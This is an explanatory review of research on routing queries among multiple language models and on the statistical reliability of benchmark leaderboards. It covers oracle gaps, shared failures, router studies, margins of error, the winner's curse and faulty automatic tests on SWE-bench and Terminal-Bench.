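Judge models make errors too. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) gave 51,689 questions to four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, and a judge model found no fully correct answer to 17% of them. On MMLU the judge's figure was 20.5%, but by the answer key the largest model missed only 17.9%, so the share that all four missed can't be higher than that. A tight limit on answer length also cut off 65% of the MMLU replies. On MedQA, a medical test, the judge was too lenient with the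 larger models because it rewarded fluent medical prose that led to the wrong option. Its figure of 3.0% may therefore be too low, though the answer key shows only that the true share is at most 16.7%.

### What zero in 330 can rule out

After the audit, the best model answered 326 of the 330 maths questions correctly (98.8%), so combining models could add at most 1.2 points, down from 11.2 in June. Grading errors that rejected one model's correct answer and accepted another's had made the models look more different than they were. An oracle gains points from these errors, but no router could learn to predict them.

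The true rate could be above zero even though the count was zero. If the models all failed on 0.9% of questions like these, a sample of 330 would still contain no such question about one time in twenty. The count therefore makes a rate much above 1% unlikely and almost completely rules out June's 5.2%. A rate of one in 200 is still possible, and would mean about 5,000 shared failures for someone who asks a million questions.

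The possible gain also depends on the best model's true accuracy, which is probably a little lower than 98.8%, because the top score among 67 tends to include some luck. Allowing for this, Chen puts the lower limit at 95.2%. With no co-failures, a perfect router could then gain at most 4.8 points. Either way, the best model alone already gets almost everything right on questions like these.

The co-failure rate also depends on the size of the pool. Adding a model can't raise it, but calling 67 models for each question is impractical. A pool of three or five has a higher co-failure rate than all 67, though the rate can't exceed the error rate of the pool's best member. On these maths questions, any pool that includes the best model fails together on at most 1.2%, but the limit may be higher on harder tests. Tieman and Markou found enough questions that all five members of a committee missed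 to study shared failure on nine of their ten benchmarks, all except GSM8K.

### Knowing which model to trust

On these tests, questions that every model in a large pool gets wrong look rare, and the difficulty is picking a model that is right. The possible gain from a router is largest on GPQA-Diamond. In June, the best of 52 models scored 84.6% on 130 questions with options, and every question was answered correctly by at least one model, so an oracle that always picked a correct model would have gained 15.4 points. A router could not capture all of that gain, because the oracle also gets credit for lucky guesses. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten independent guessers is right is 94%. The 54 questions without options are better evidence, because a guess is much less likely to be right there.

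Luck also comes from the randomness in how models generate answers. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) points out in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* that a router must pick a model before seeing its answer, while an oracle picks after seeing all the answers. If two models each have a 50% chance of getting a question right, the router can't do better than 50%, but an oracle that sees one independent answer from each will find a right one 75% of the time.

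To measure the difference, he used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models, and assumed that chance affects each model's answers independently. The oracle scored higher than the best possible advance choice of model, by 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. Calling several models and checking their answers could gain some of these points, but a router that makes one call could not.

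Josef Chen's June study also trained a router on a mixture of subjects. It captured about 9% of the possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero. The September correction neither repeats nor withdraws this result. If the mixture had grading faults like those in MATH-500, part of the possible gain would not have been real, and the result would be weaker evidence against routers. Chen trained no router on the GPQA questions, where the gain was largest, because his records didn't include their text.

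Another June result concerns the dispute over Self-MoA. On MMLU-Pro, Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 among the repeated answers and 0.42 among answers from different models. With three answers on each side, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average across 60 splits of the data. Its 2.0-point lead on MATH-500 could have been chance. The correction doesn't cover this comparison either. The MMLU-Pro result reasonably supports mixing models of similar strength, but the MATH-500 result rests on the faulty grading.

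### Long tasks are largely untested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions that a model answers in one go. Josef Chen left out models that reason at length before answering, because their long outputs are harder to grade within a fixed budget. His pool of models dates from June, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Tieman and Markou leave tool use and multi-agent work to future research.

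The limit also applies differently to long tasks, because a system can switch models partway. Suppose a job has two steps, and model A can do only the first and model B only the second. Neither model can finish the job alone, so the co-failure rate is 100%, and a router that assigns the whole job to one model must fail. A router that chooses again at each step, as Fugu does, can finish it. For such a system, the relevant rate is how often every model fails at a given step. That is much harder to measure, because the quality of each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

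Shared failures could also be more common in agent work, because a misleading error message or incomplete instructions can lead every model to make the same mistake. An audit would have to separate these cases from tasks with broken tests, as one did for the maths questions. Coding benchmarks are also known to have grading faults.

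## Can a router pick the right model for each question?

A router has to choose a model before any model has answered, using only the question and a record of how the models did on earlier questions.

### Looking up similar questions

The simplest routers use nearest neighbours. They need a set of past questions with graded answers from every model in the pool. A small language model called an encoder turns each question into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. To compare two vectors, the router multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

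Suppose someone asks which gas forms when zinc meets hydrochloric acid. The router finds the five most similar questions in its stock:

| Past question | Similarity | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does sodium form in water? | 0.93 | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Which acid does vinegar contain? | 0.90 | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Which gas do plants take in? | 0.86 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Which metals rust? | 0.84 | – | ✓ | – |
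| Who discovered oxygen? | 0.81 | ✓ | – | – |
| Share right | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Model B did best on these, so B gets the new question. The router can also account for cost by subtracting λ times the price of a call from each model's share of right answers. Suppose a call to A costs 1 cent, B 3 cents and C half a cent, and the user would give up 15 points of accuracy to save a cent, which makes λ 0.15 for each cent. A scores 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, B scores 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 and C scores 0.40 − 0.075 = 0.325, so A gets the question. Five neighbours give an unreliable estimate, and real routers often use 100 or more.

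Many trained routers use the same graded questions to train a small neural network that predicts each model's chance of being right from the question's vector. The network can learn which parts of the vector matter, while a plain lookup treats them all alike. Fugu's selection head is a trained router of this kind. Other methods predict which of two models will do better, or only choose between one strong model and one cheap one. Avengers, which falls between a lookup and a trained router, sorts the past questions into 64 clusters of similar vectors and sends each new question to the model that did best in its cluster, without training a neural network.

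### Small gains over the best model

LLMRouterBench, by Li and colleagues (not the group that tested Self-MoA), compares ten such methods on 21 datasets and 33 models, with about 400,000 graded answers. The models are split into a pool of 20 small open models and a pool of 13 flagship models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each score below is an average over datasets, so a set of 60 competition problems counts as much as one with thousands of questions.

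| | 20 small models | 13 flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Model picked at random | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0 (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

On the small models, the best router was Avengers, which scored 3.9 points higher than Qwen3-8B. That gain is about a sixth of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the oracle, but most of the 5.1 points available from choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight, so the router may have learned little more than how to tell maths from code. The other leading methods scored about the same as Avengers, but RouterDC, a trained method, scored 61.3, well below using Qwen3-8B for everything. The quality of the encoder hardly mattered, as replacing Avengers' 7-billion-parameter encoder with a 23-million-parameter one lowered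 its score by less than a point.

The routers did worst on questions that few models can answer. On 410 of the test questions, at most three of the 20 small models were right, and Avengers picked a correct model for 24.6% of them. Picking at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so Avengers had learned a little about these questions.

Adding models to the pool also has limited benefit. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's score rises quickly over the first few models and then flattens, and that a small pool of the most accurate models can have a higher oracle score than a larger random one.

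### Why different routers score the same

Like LLMRouterBench, *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar scores among the top routing methods. It tested 21 methods on five benchmarks, with six encoders. The top five methods on each benchmark differed by 0.22 points on average, with no statistically significant difference among them. Nearest-neighbour lookup, a baseline that takes almost no design work, came second overall. Even the best combinations of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

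The routers' gains over the best single model varied much more. The oracle beat that model by 11.4 points on one benchmark and by 37.2 on another. Subtracting the best router's distance from the oracle leaves a gain of less than one point on the first benchmark and more than seven on the second. So a router can be well worth using with some pools of models and nearly worthless with others, and the choice of routing method makes little difference to whether it helps.

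Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, and rarely which model will get a particular question right. To test this, they separated out hard questions, which at most three models in the pool got right (or at most 30% of the pool, if that is more). These made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. The routers' choices barely changed on these questions, and they kept picking the strongest overall models even though the right answers came from models across the pool.

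This would explain why routers that make quite different choices end up with the same score. Two good routers can pick different models on as many as 70% of the questions. On the researchers' own benchmark, if a typical pair picked different models on 1,000 questions, both routers would be right or both would be wrong on about 855 of them. The other 145 would split almost evenly, with one router right on perhaps 78 and the other on 67.

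More training data could in principle teach routers the finer distinctions. The researchers increased the number of questions from 23,027 to 302,371, which took about 2.8 million graded answers from nine models. They also tripled the size of the encoder and trained it together with the router instead of keeping it fixed. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of eight trained routers by 1.24 points on average, leaving them 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearly all of the gain came from combining more data with training the encoder. Plain nearest-neighbour lookup, with the added questions and larger encoder, matched the average of the eight.

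### How much of the gap is luck

Part of the oracle's lead is luck, so none of this shows that a better router could close the gap. Teng-Ruei Chen estimated that part at 0.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the test.

Lu and colleagues concluded from their own check that luck matters little. They collected ten answers per question from each of their nine models and counted a model as right on a question if most of its ten answers were correct. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router.

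The check is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the majority rule removes the luck of weak models but also credits strong models for answers they give unreliably. If two models each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, most of their ten answers will probably be right, so both count as right and the oracle scores the full mark, but a router that makes one call still succeeds only 60% of the time. Second, the researchers still used the router's old score of 68.4% for comparison. That score would probably have changed under the new rule as well, and if it rose, the gap would be smaller than 13.3 points.

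Chen's measure avoids this problem because it uses each model's success rate on a question. His figures come from other models and tests, so they can't be subtracted directly from a gap of 10.6 to 29.4 points. But if luck contributes a similar amount elsewhere, it accounts for a modest part of most gaps.

How much of the oracle's advantage is noise depends on how different the models are. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied an extreme case, five copies of one 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed used in training. They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least 10% of the time, and the oracle appeared to beat the best copy by 0.113. A test for sampling noise reproduced 0.096 of this gap, or 85%, and neither routers nor votes among the copies helped detectably. In a control where the models specialised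 in a predictable way, a router recovered about half of the gap. *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for routing between video generators, is an intermediate case. It chose the best generator for each prompt from one random run and scored the choice on another, and 47% of the advantage remained.

Grading can also make the gap look larger than it is, as Josef Chen's audit of the maths questions showed. About two-thirds of the test questions in Lu and colleagues' benchmark are reading comprehension, and the graders score many of those by how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The oracle gets whichever of the nine models' wordings happens to match best, and taking ten samples won't remove this effect if each model words its answers consistently. The gap between the oracle and the best router was 15.6 points on reading comprehension but 6.5 on mathematics, where the graders check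 whether the result is equivalent. There were only 128 mathematics questions, and the subjects differ in other ways, so grading is only a suspected cause of the difference.

### One model for each kind of task

If the routers have mainly learned to recognise kinds of task, a simple table that assigns one model to each kind should do about as well. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested this with fourteen models from the summer of 2026, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had 294 questions of seven types, such as coding, maths, extracting data from documents and calling software tools. Each question had English, Korean and Hindi versions.

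Lee ran everything twice with the same settings and randomness set to zero, but 5.37% of the answers still got a different grade the second time. Lee therefore counted a model as right on a question only if it was right in both runs, which removes much of the luck that inflates other oracle scores.

| How the system chooses a model | Questions right, of 294 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 |
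| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The oracle beat Opus by 29 questions, and routing by task type recovered 21 of them. Routing by language as well left only six for a better router to gain, and a rerun could plausibly shift the result by more than that. Most of those six were coding questions, where grades also changed most between runs.

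Lee fitted and scored the table on the same questions, which inflates its score. Each task type has only 42 questions, and the best of fourteen models on so few questions often leads partly by luck. Each type also comes from a single source, so the table may reflect which model does well on a particular benchmark rather than on that kind of work in general. Some of the 21-question gain would probably disappear on new data.

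In LLMRouterBench, choosing the best model for each dataset recovers only 5.1 of the 23.6 points (22%) between the best small model and the oracle, compared with 72% in Lee's study. Luck probably explains most of the difference. On the four-option science questions in GPQA, the oracle over 20 small models scored 97%, while the best single model scored 59%. With that many models, at least one nearly always guesses right. Lee's rule leaves much less room for guessing, and several of Lee's seven task types aren't multiple choice. If luck is the explanation, the possible gain from routing is much smaller than the usual oracle figures suggest, and task type accounts for a large share of it.

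### Certifying a gain after trying many routers

If a researcher tests a dozen routers and reports the best, that router may have won by chance. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, worked out margins of error that stay valid after this kind of selection.

Their method puts a margin of error around the accuracy of the oracle and of every model and router, and widens each margin to allow for how many there are. It can certify a gain of at least the lowest plausible accuracy of the best router minus the highest plausible accuracy of the best model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the oracle scored 97.0% and the best of eight small models 87.3%, a gap of 9.7 points. An ordinary margin of error puts that gap between 6.6 and 13.6 points, while the method's wider margins put it between 1.6 and 18.1.

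On four datasets, the strict method certified that the oracle beats the best model by at least 1.6 to 18.1 points, depending on the dataset. It could not certify any gain for the three routers tested, which were nearest-neighbour lookup, a simple classifier and a more elaborate trained one. The lowest plausible gain was zero on every dataset, even for the best of the eleven policies formed by these routers and the eight single models.

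The data fit a large gain from routing as well as none, with the highest plausible gains between 12.2 and 20.9 points. The best router's measured gain was 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's lead. The datasets had 200 to 300 questions each, and margins of error shrink only with the square root of the number of questions, so certifying the 2.6-point gain by this method would take roughly 12,000 questions. Picking one router in advance and comparing it with the best model on fresh questions would take fewer.

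Part of the oracle's certified lead may come from weak models guessing correctly. Three of the four datasets are multiple choice, and the pool included models as weak as TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Certification shows that the oracle would beat the best model again on new questions of the same kind, but lucky guesses would help it there too.

### Questions unlike the training data

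All the routers so far were tested on questions from the same benchmarks as their stock of past questions. A company's own questions may be unlike any in that stock. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues tested this case in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (October 2026) by removing one benchmark at a time from the stock and then routing that benchmark's questions. They used two collections, one from seven benchmarks and the other from six.

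When accuracy alone counted, no router beat the best single model on the unfamiliar questions.

The researchers traced this to the neighbours. When the stock includes a question's own benchmark, more than 95% of the question's 100 nearest neighbours come from that benchmark, and the lookup works like a task-type table. When the researchers removed that benchmark, most of the neighbours came from one other benchmark with a similar topic or style, which was rarely the one that best predicted which model to use. For example, a medical question might be matched with biology questions even if the models that do well on one do badly on the other.

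Torti and colleagues then replaced the encoder. They ran the question through the first 21 layers of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without generating an answer, and used its internal state as the vector. Because a chat model is trained to respond to requests, its internal state may hold more about what answering a question requires than the vector from an ordinary encoder, which is trained to match texts by meaning. With the new vectors, the neighbours shared the question's answer format (multiple choice or free text) 99.9% of the time on the first collection, up from 76.4%, and 90.2% of the time on the second, up from 58.9%.

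This improved routing on a combined score of accuracy minus a cost penalty, averaged over thirteen penalty sizes. On the first collection, the best single model and nearest-neighbour lookup with an ordinary encoder both scored 0.662, and the same lookup with the new vectors scored 0.701. On the second collection, the figures were 0.758, 0.753 and 0.773, respectively. Most of the improvement appeared when the score penalised cost. The model pools date from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o period, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

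Someone whose questions differ from those in public benchmarks therefore has little reason to expect better answers from a ready-made router. The router would need a set of their own questions, with graded answers from every model in the pool.

### What routing saves

Routers do much better on cost. The figures below are for LLMRouterBench's flagship pool, with GPT-5's cost set to 100. Avengers-Pro is a version of Avengers that accounts for price.

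| System | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0 | 100 |
| Avengers-Pro, ignoring cost | 68.6 | 106 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | 89 |
| Avengers-Pro, moderate weight on cost | 66.2 | 70 |
| FrugalGPT, a two-model cascade | 59.7 | 47 |
| Avengers-Pro, heavy weight on cost | 59.7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7 | 6 |
| Oracle | 85.7 | 18 |

Li and colleagues tried 101 settings of Avengers-Pro on the test questions, and the largest saving at GPT-5's accuracy was 31.7%, so a customer who has to fix the setting in advance might save a little less. The cascade asked Qwen3-235B first, then GPT-5 if the answer seemed doubtful. Avengers-Pro reached the cascade's score for less than a fifth of the price.

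Routing saves money on tasks where a cheap model does at least as well as the expensive one. RouteLLM chooses only between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, which costs about an eighteenth as much. It beat GPT-5 by 6.8 points on short factual questions and by 11.3 on open-ended requests, the two datasets where Qwen scored higher than GPT-5. It gained almost nothing on the other datasets.

Lee's study used newer models and found a larger saving. Lee's final table assigns a fixed model to each combination of task type and language, and uses the cheaper of two models where the better one changed between runs. It answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly for $3.33, whereas Claude Opus 5 answered 245 correctly for $7.69. That is a saving of 57%, although the 17 extra right answers are again partly a result of fitting the table to the test. Shihab and colleagues found that cost-aware routers made small gains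 in accuracy at 62% to 78% of the cost of the reference model. The savings vary a lot with the pool of models and their prices, but routers saved money in all three studies.

Saving money may be easier for a router than improving answers, because it only has to spot questions that a cheap model can handle, and those are often easy to recognise. To improve answers, it has to spot the questions on which the best model fails and a weaker one succeeds. *VidRouteBench* gives this explanation for its result. Its pool included cheap and expensive settings of the same generators, and a router learned a good deal about when the cheap setting was good enough. The same method found almost no predictable specialisation in RewardBench, which has twelve closed models with only one setting each.

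Routers in commercial use have had less testing. Li and colleagues tested the automatic router from OpenRouter, the marketplace behind Fusion, with the models it offered in December 2025. It averaged 49.7 on the nine datasets it could run, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6 on the same datasets. A random choice among the benchmark's own flagship models would have scored 55.0. The router cost about 23% less than GPT-5. Its pool included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also contained many weaker models, and the router often chose models other than those two. The service may have changed since.

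OpenAI also built a router into GPT-5. LLMRouterBench tests GPT-5 as a single model at a fixed reasoning setting, so GPT-5's score there doesn't measure how well OpenAI's router chooses.

### Reading part of the answer

If routers already get all the information they can from the question, they need another source. Lu and colleagues suggest having each model start an answer and letting the router read these beginnings, since an attempt can reveal difficulties that the question doesn't, but they have not tested the idea. This approach need not be expensive. If three equally priced models each write the first tenth of an answer and the router picks one to finish, the text costs 1.2 times as much as a single full answer, plus the cost of having all three read the question.

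Reading the models' complete answers may not make it much easier to choose between them. Shihab and colleagues also tried a verifier that reads the answers of all eight models before choosing one. It scored 89.3% on ARC-Challenge, against 88.7% for the best router that sees only the question, and it did not help on the other datasets. However, the models were small, the questions were short, and a multiple-choice answer shows very little of how a model reached it.

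Partial answers should be more useful on long tasks, where a wrong approach often shows early, such as when a coding model edits the wrong file. Fugu already has access to such evidence because it can switch models between steps. A test would have to compare the choices of a router given the first few steps of each model's work with those of a router given only the question, at the same total cost.

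## Are the differences at the top of a leaderboard real?

A router learns from past scores which model to use, and someone who uses a single model usually picks it by its score. If the gap between two models' scores is due to chance, it is not a sound basis for either choice.

### The margin of error on a score

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks it could have contained. If a model would solve 80% of all such tasks, its score on 500 of them will differ slightly from 80%, depending on which tasks the designers picked and on chance in the model's answers. The typical size of this difference is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of all such tasks the model would solve and *n* is the number of tasks in the benchmark. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure,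 so the margin of error is 3.5 points either way.

Many agent tests are smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks with three attempts at each. A model that scores 50% has a margin of error of 7 points if the 198 attempts are as informative as 198 different tasks, and 12 points if all three attempts at a task always end the same way. The true margin is between the two.

Repeating a test shows how much of the error comes from the model's own randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups of open models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Setting the randomness to zero did not help, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small variations. Two runs usually diverged within the first few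 percent of the text, and these early differences grew into different solutions.

Averaging more runs removes only part of the error, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. One of the models, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, which gives a single run a standard error of 2.2 points. Its scores varied from run to run by about 1.1 points, so averaging any number of runs would lower the standard error only to about 1.9 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those runs would establish the improvement only on the same 500 tasks.

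Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on changing web applications, ran its whole evaluation three times for the closed models. The grades of Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the 0.001 gap between these two models is noise. Claude Fable 5 varied by only 0.004. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, but the gaps of 0.05 or more between groups of models were at least about twice the largest variation.

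### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Leaderboards give every model the same tasks, so the gap between two models' scores depends only on the tasks that one solves and the other fails. This usually makes the gap more certain than it would be if each model took its own set of tasks. In that case, the errors in both scores would affect the gap, and for two models near 80% on 500 tasks each, its margin of error would be about 5 points.

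Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 390, a lead of 2 percentage points. If they disagree on 60 tasks, A alone solved 35 and B alone solved 25. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the typical lead after 60 tosses is √60, or 7.7. A lead of more than 1.96 × 7.7 = 15.2 tasks would arise by chance only about one time in twenty, so A's lead of 10 could easily be luck. If the models disagreed on only 20 tasks, with A winning 15 and B winning 5, the threshold would be 1.96 × √20 = 8.8, and the same 10-task lead would just exceed it. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two systems on pass/fail tasks.

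The overlap in errors that makes voting less useful therefore makes comparisons more precise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked 40 pairs of models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Treating the two models' scores as separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as comparing the models task by task.

Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one observed. The same was true of four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. That count rose to six after Kotawala accounted for the tendency of a model's results on questions from the same subject to be correlated.

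### How close the leading coding agents are

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller gaps between neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified. Each entry is an agent, meaning a model together with its scaffold. The two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and the next six entries were within 14 tasks of them. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect their order.

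In the top 30, neighbouring entries typically differed by one task in total score but disagreed on 61 tasks. With that many disagreements, an agent needs a lead of 16 tasks, or 3.2 points, to pass the test, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close. On a larger SWE-bench set, with 2,294 tasks and 24 agents scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The test can separate agents when they differ widely and there are enough tasks.

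These counts also provide some of the missing evidence on shared failures in long tasks. All ten agents failed 51 tasks, a co-failure rate of 10.2%. Most of these tasks are probably hard rather than broken, since annotators who timed the tasks before these agents existed expected a third of them to take a person more than an hour. An oracle over the top ten agents would solve 449 tasks, 10.6 points more than the best agent alone, and an oracle over the top two would gain 3.6 points. Part of the oracle's gain is luck, because a single model also solves more tasks when it gets several attempts. In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one attempt and 76.2% in at least one of five, a gain of 12.7 points. The two gains aren't directly comparable, since Devstral-2 had more room to improve, but the oracle's gain is only weak evidence that different agents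 complement one another.

### The winner's curse

A model that comes first on a leaderboard is usually both able and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *SOTA or Luck?* with two simulated models whose true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%. Across 3,000 simulated benchmarks of 500 tasks each, the winning score averaged 51.5%, while the winner's true success rate averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43.4% of the time.

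For real leaderboards nobody knows the true abilities, so Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement with a bootstrap, a method that treats the tasks in hand as a stand-in for all possible tasks and draws new samples from them. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and score every entry on them.
2. Re-rank the entries, take the winner of this draw, and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score in the draw. An entry that wins a draw with 81% but has 77% on the full set contributes 4 points.
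3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the results.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

The draws have fewer than 500 tasks because two equally good entries will still get slightly different scores on the full set by luck, and draws of 500 would make that gap look real. Smaller draws add enough noise to hide it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two tied leaders by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also record the range of ranks each entry takes across the draws, excluding the highest and lowest tenth. Both leaders range from first to sixth. The researchers group entries into a tier if their ranges all have at least one rank in common, and the top tier has 13 of the 173 entries.

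The record score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point overstatement. Xu and colleagues estimated the overstatement from a February 2026 leaderboard, so it is only a rough guide to how much luck contributed to each earlier record. A small rise may still be real, but each of these seven is weak evidence of progress on its own.

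Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. The correction was larger than 1 point on seven benchmarks, and the top tier included more than one model on 12.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, chose a winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. The correction works less well when one model is far ahead. In a simulation with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points when the true overstatement was about 0.01. It also corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it doesn't remove the inflation when a company trains on the test or reports scores selectively.

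The winner's curse harms the person choosing a model less than it might seem. In the example with two simulated models, always choosing the higher scorer gives an average true ability of 50.3%, while always choosing the better model would give 50.5%. Picking the wrong one of two nearly equal models makes very little difference on tasks like those in the test. The winner's curse matters more for someone who pays extra for the winner or expects it to perform as well as its score.

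### How many models share first place

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) also sorts agents into tiers, going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. In September 2024 the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier, and those on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, formed two.

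The number of entries that share the top tier of SWE-bench Verified depends on the rule:

| Analysis | Entries in the top tier | With a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, top 30 | 8 | 19, allowing for the number of comparisons |
| Xu and colleagues, all 173 | 13 | 29, with wider ranges of ranks (99%) |
| Dong and colleagues, top 30 | 23 | 5, with stricter grading |

The rules that demand the most evidence before separating two agents produce the largest tiers. The tier sizes don't show how many agents are equally good. The test by Dong and colleagues reliably detects gaps of about 6.3 points, so it could miss a real difference of 3 points. When they resampled the tasks, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time.

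### When the automatic tests are wrong

All these calculations assume that a solution that passes the tests is correct. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked the solutions that the top 30 agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. One task asks for a change to how Django, a widely used web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 solutions passed even though they fail when the password is a number.

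To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for the parts of the code that the original tests never ran. They also had a model write plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place, and the agent that had been second took the lead with 65.4%. A model may write tests that wrongly reject a correct solution. The method includes a step to loosen such tests, but it may miss some.

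Dong and colleagues used these stricter tests to check whether correcting the errors would settle the order at the top. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. These errors were much larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents, which were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points. The correction helped to identify a leading group by shrinking the top tier from 23 agents to five. But it reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had a gap, and deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbours was therefore close to noise both before and after the correction.

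Tests can also reject good work. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In more than half of these, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, but its test failed any agent that changed the database file at all, a rule the instructions didn't mention. Other tasks were defective because a software package or web page had changed since their release. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the agents' order (rank correlation 0.958).

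### What a pass leaves out

Many tasks take a detailed measurement but record only a pass or fail. For example, a test of a faster database query times the query but records only whether it met the time limit. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 with tests that also printed the measurement. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, every attempt by the three models passed, but Opus 5's typical solution made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two models' solutions made it 1.3 times as fast.

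The agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also differed in cost, with a typical run costing from $0.44 to $2.47. Someone choosing between them can be far more certain of this difference than of the difference in their scores.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for tasks with a measurable result. It compares the result *J* with two fixed points, a weak baseline and a good reference:

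score = log(*J* / *J*_baseline) / log(*J*_reference / *J*_baseline)

Results below the baseline count as 0, and no result earns more than 3. ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests without perfect answers, shows how this works. The baseline is a human contestant a quarter of the way up the ranking, and the reference is the median human. If these two earned 1,000 and 2,000 contest points (invented figures), models would score as follows:

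| Contest points | Pass/fail against the median human | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 2 |
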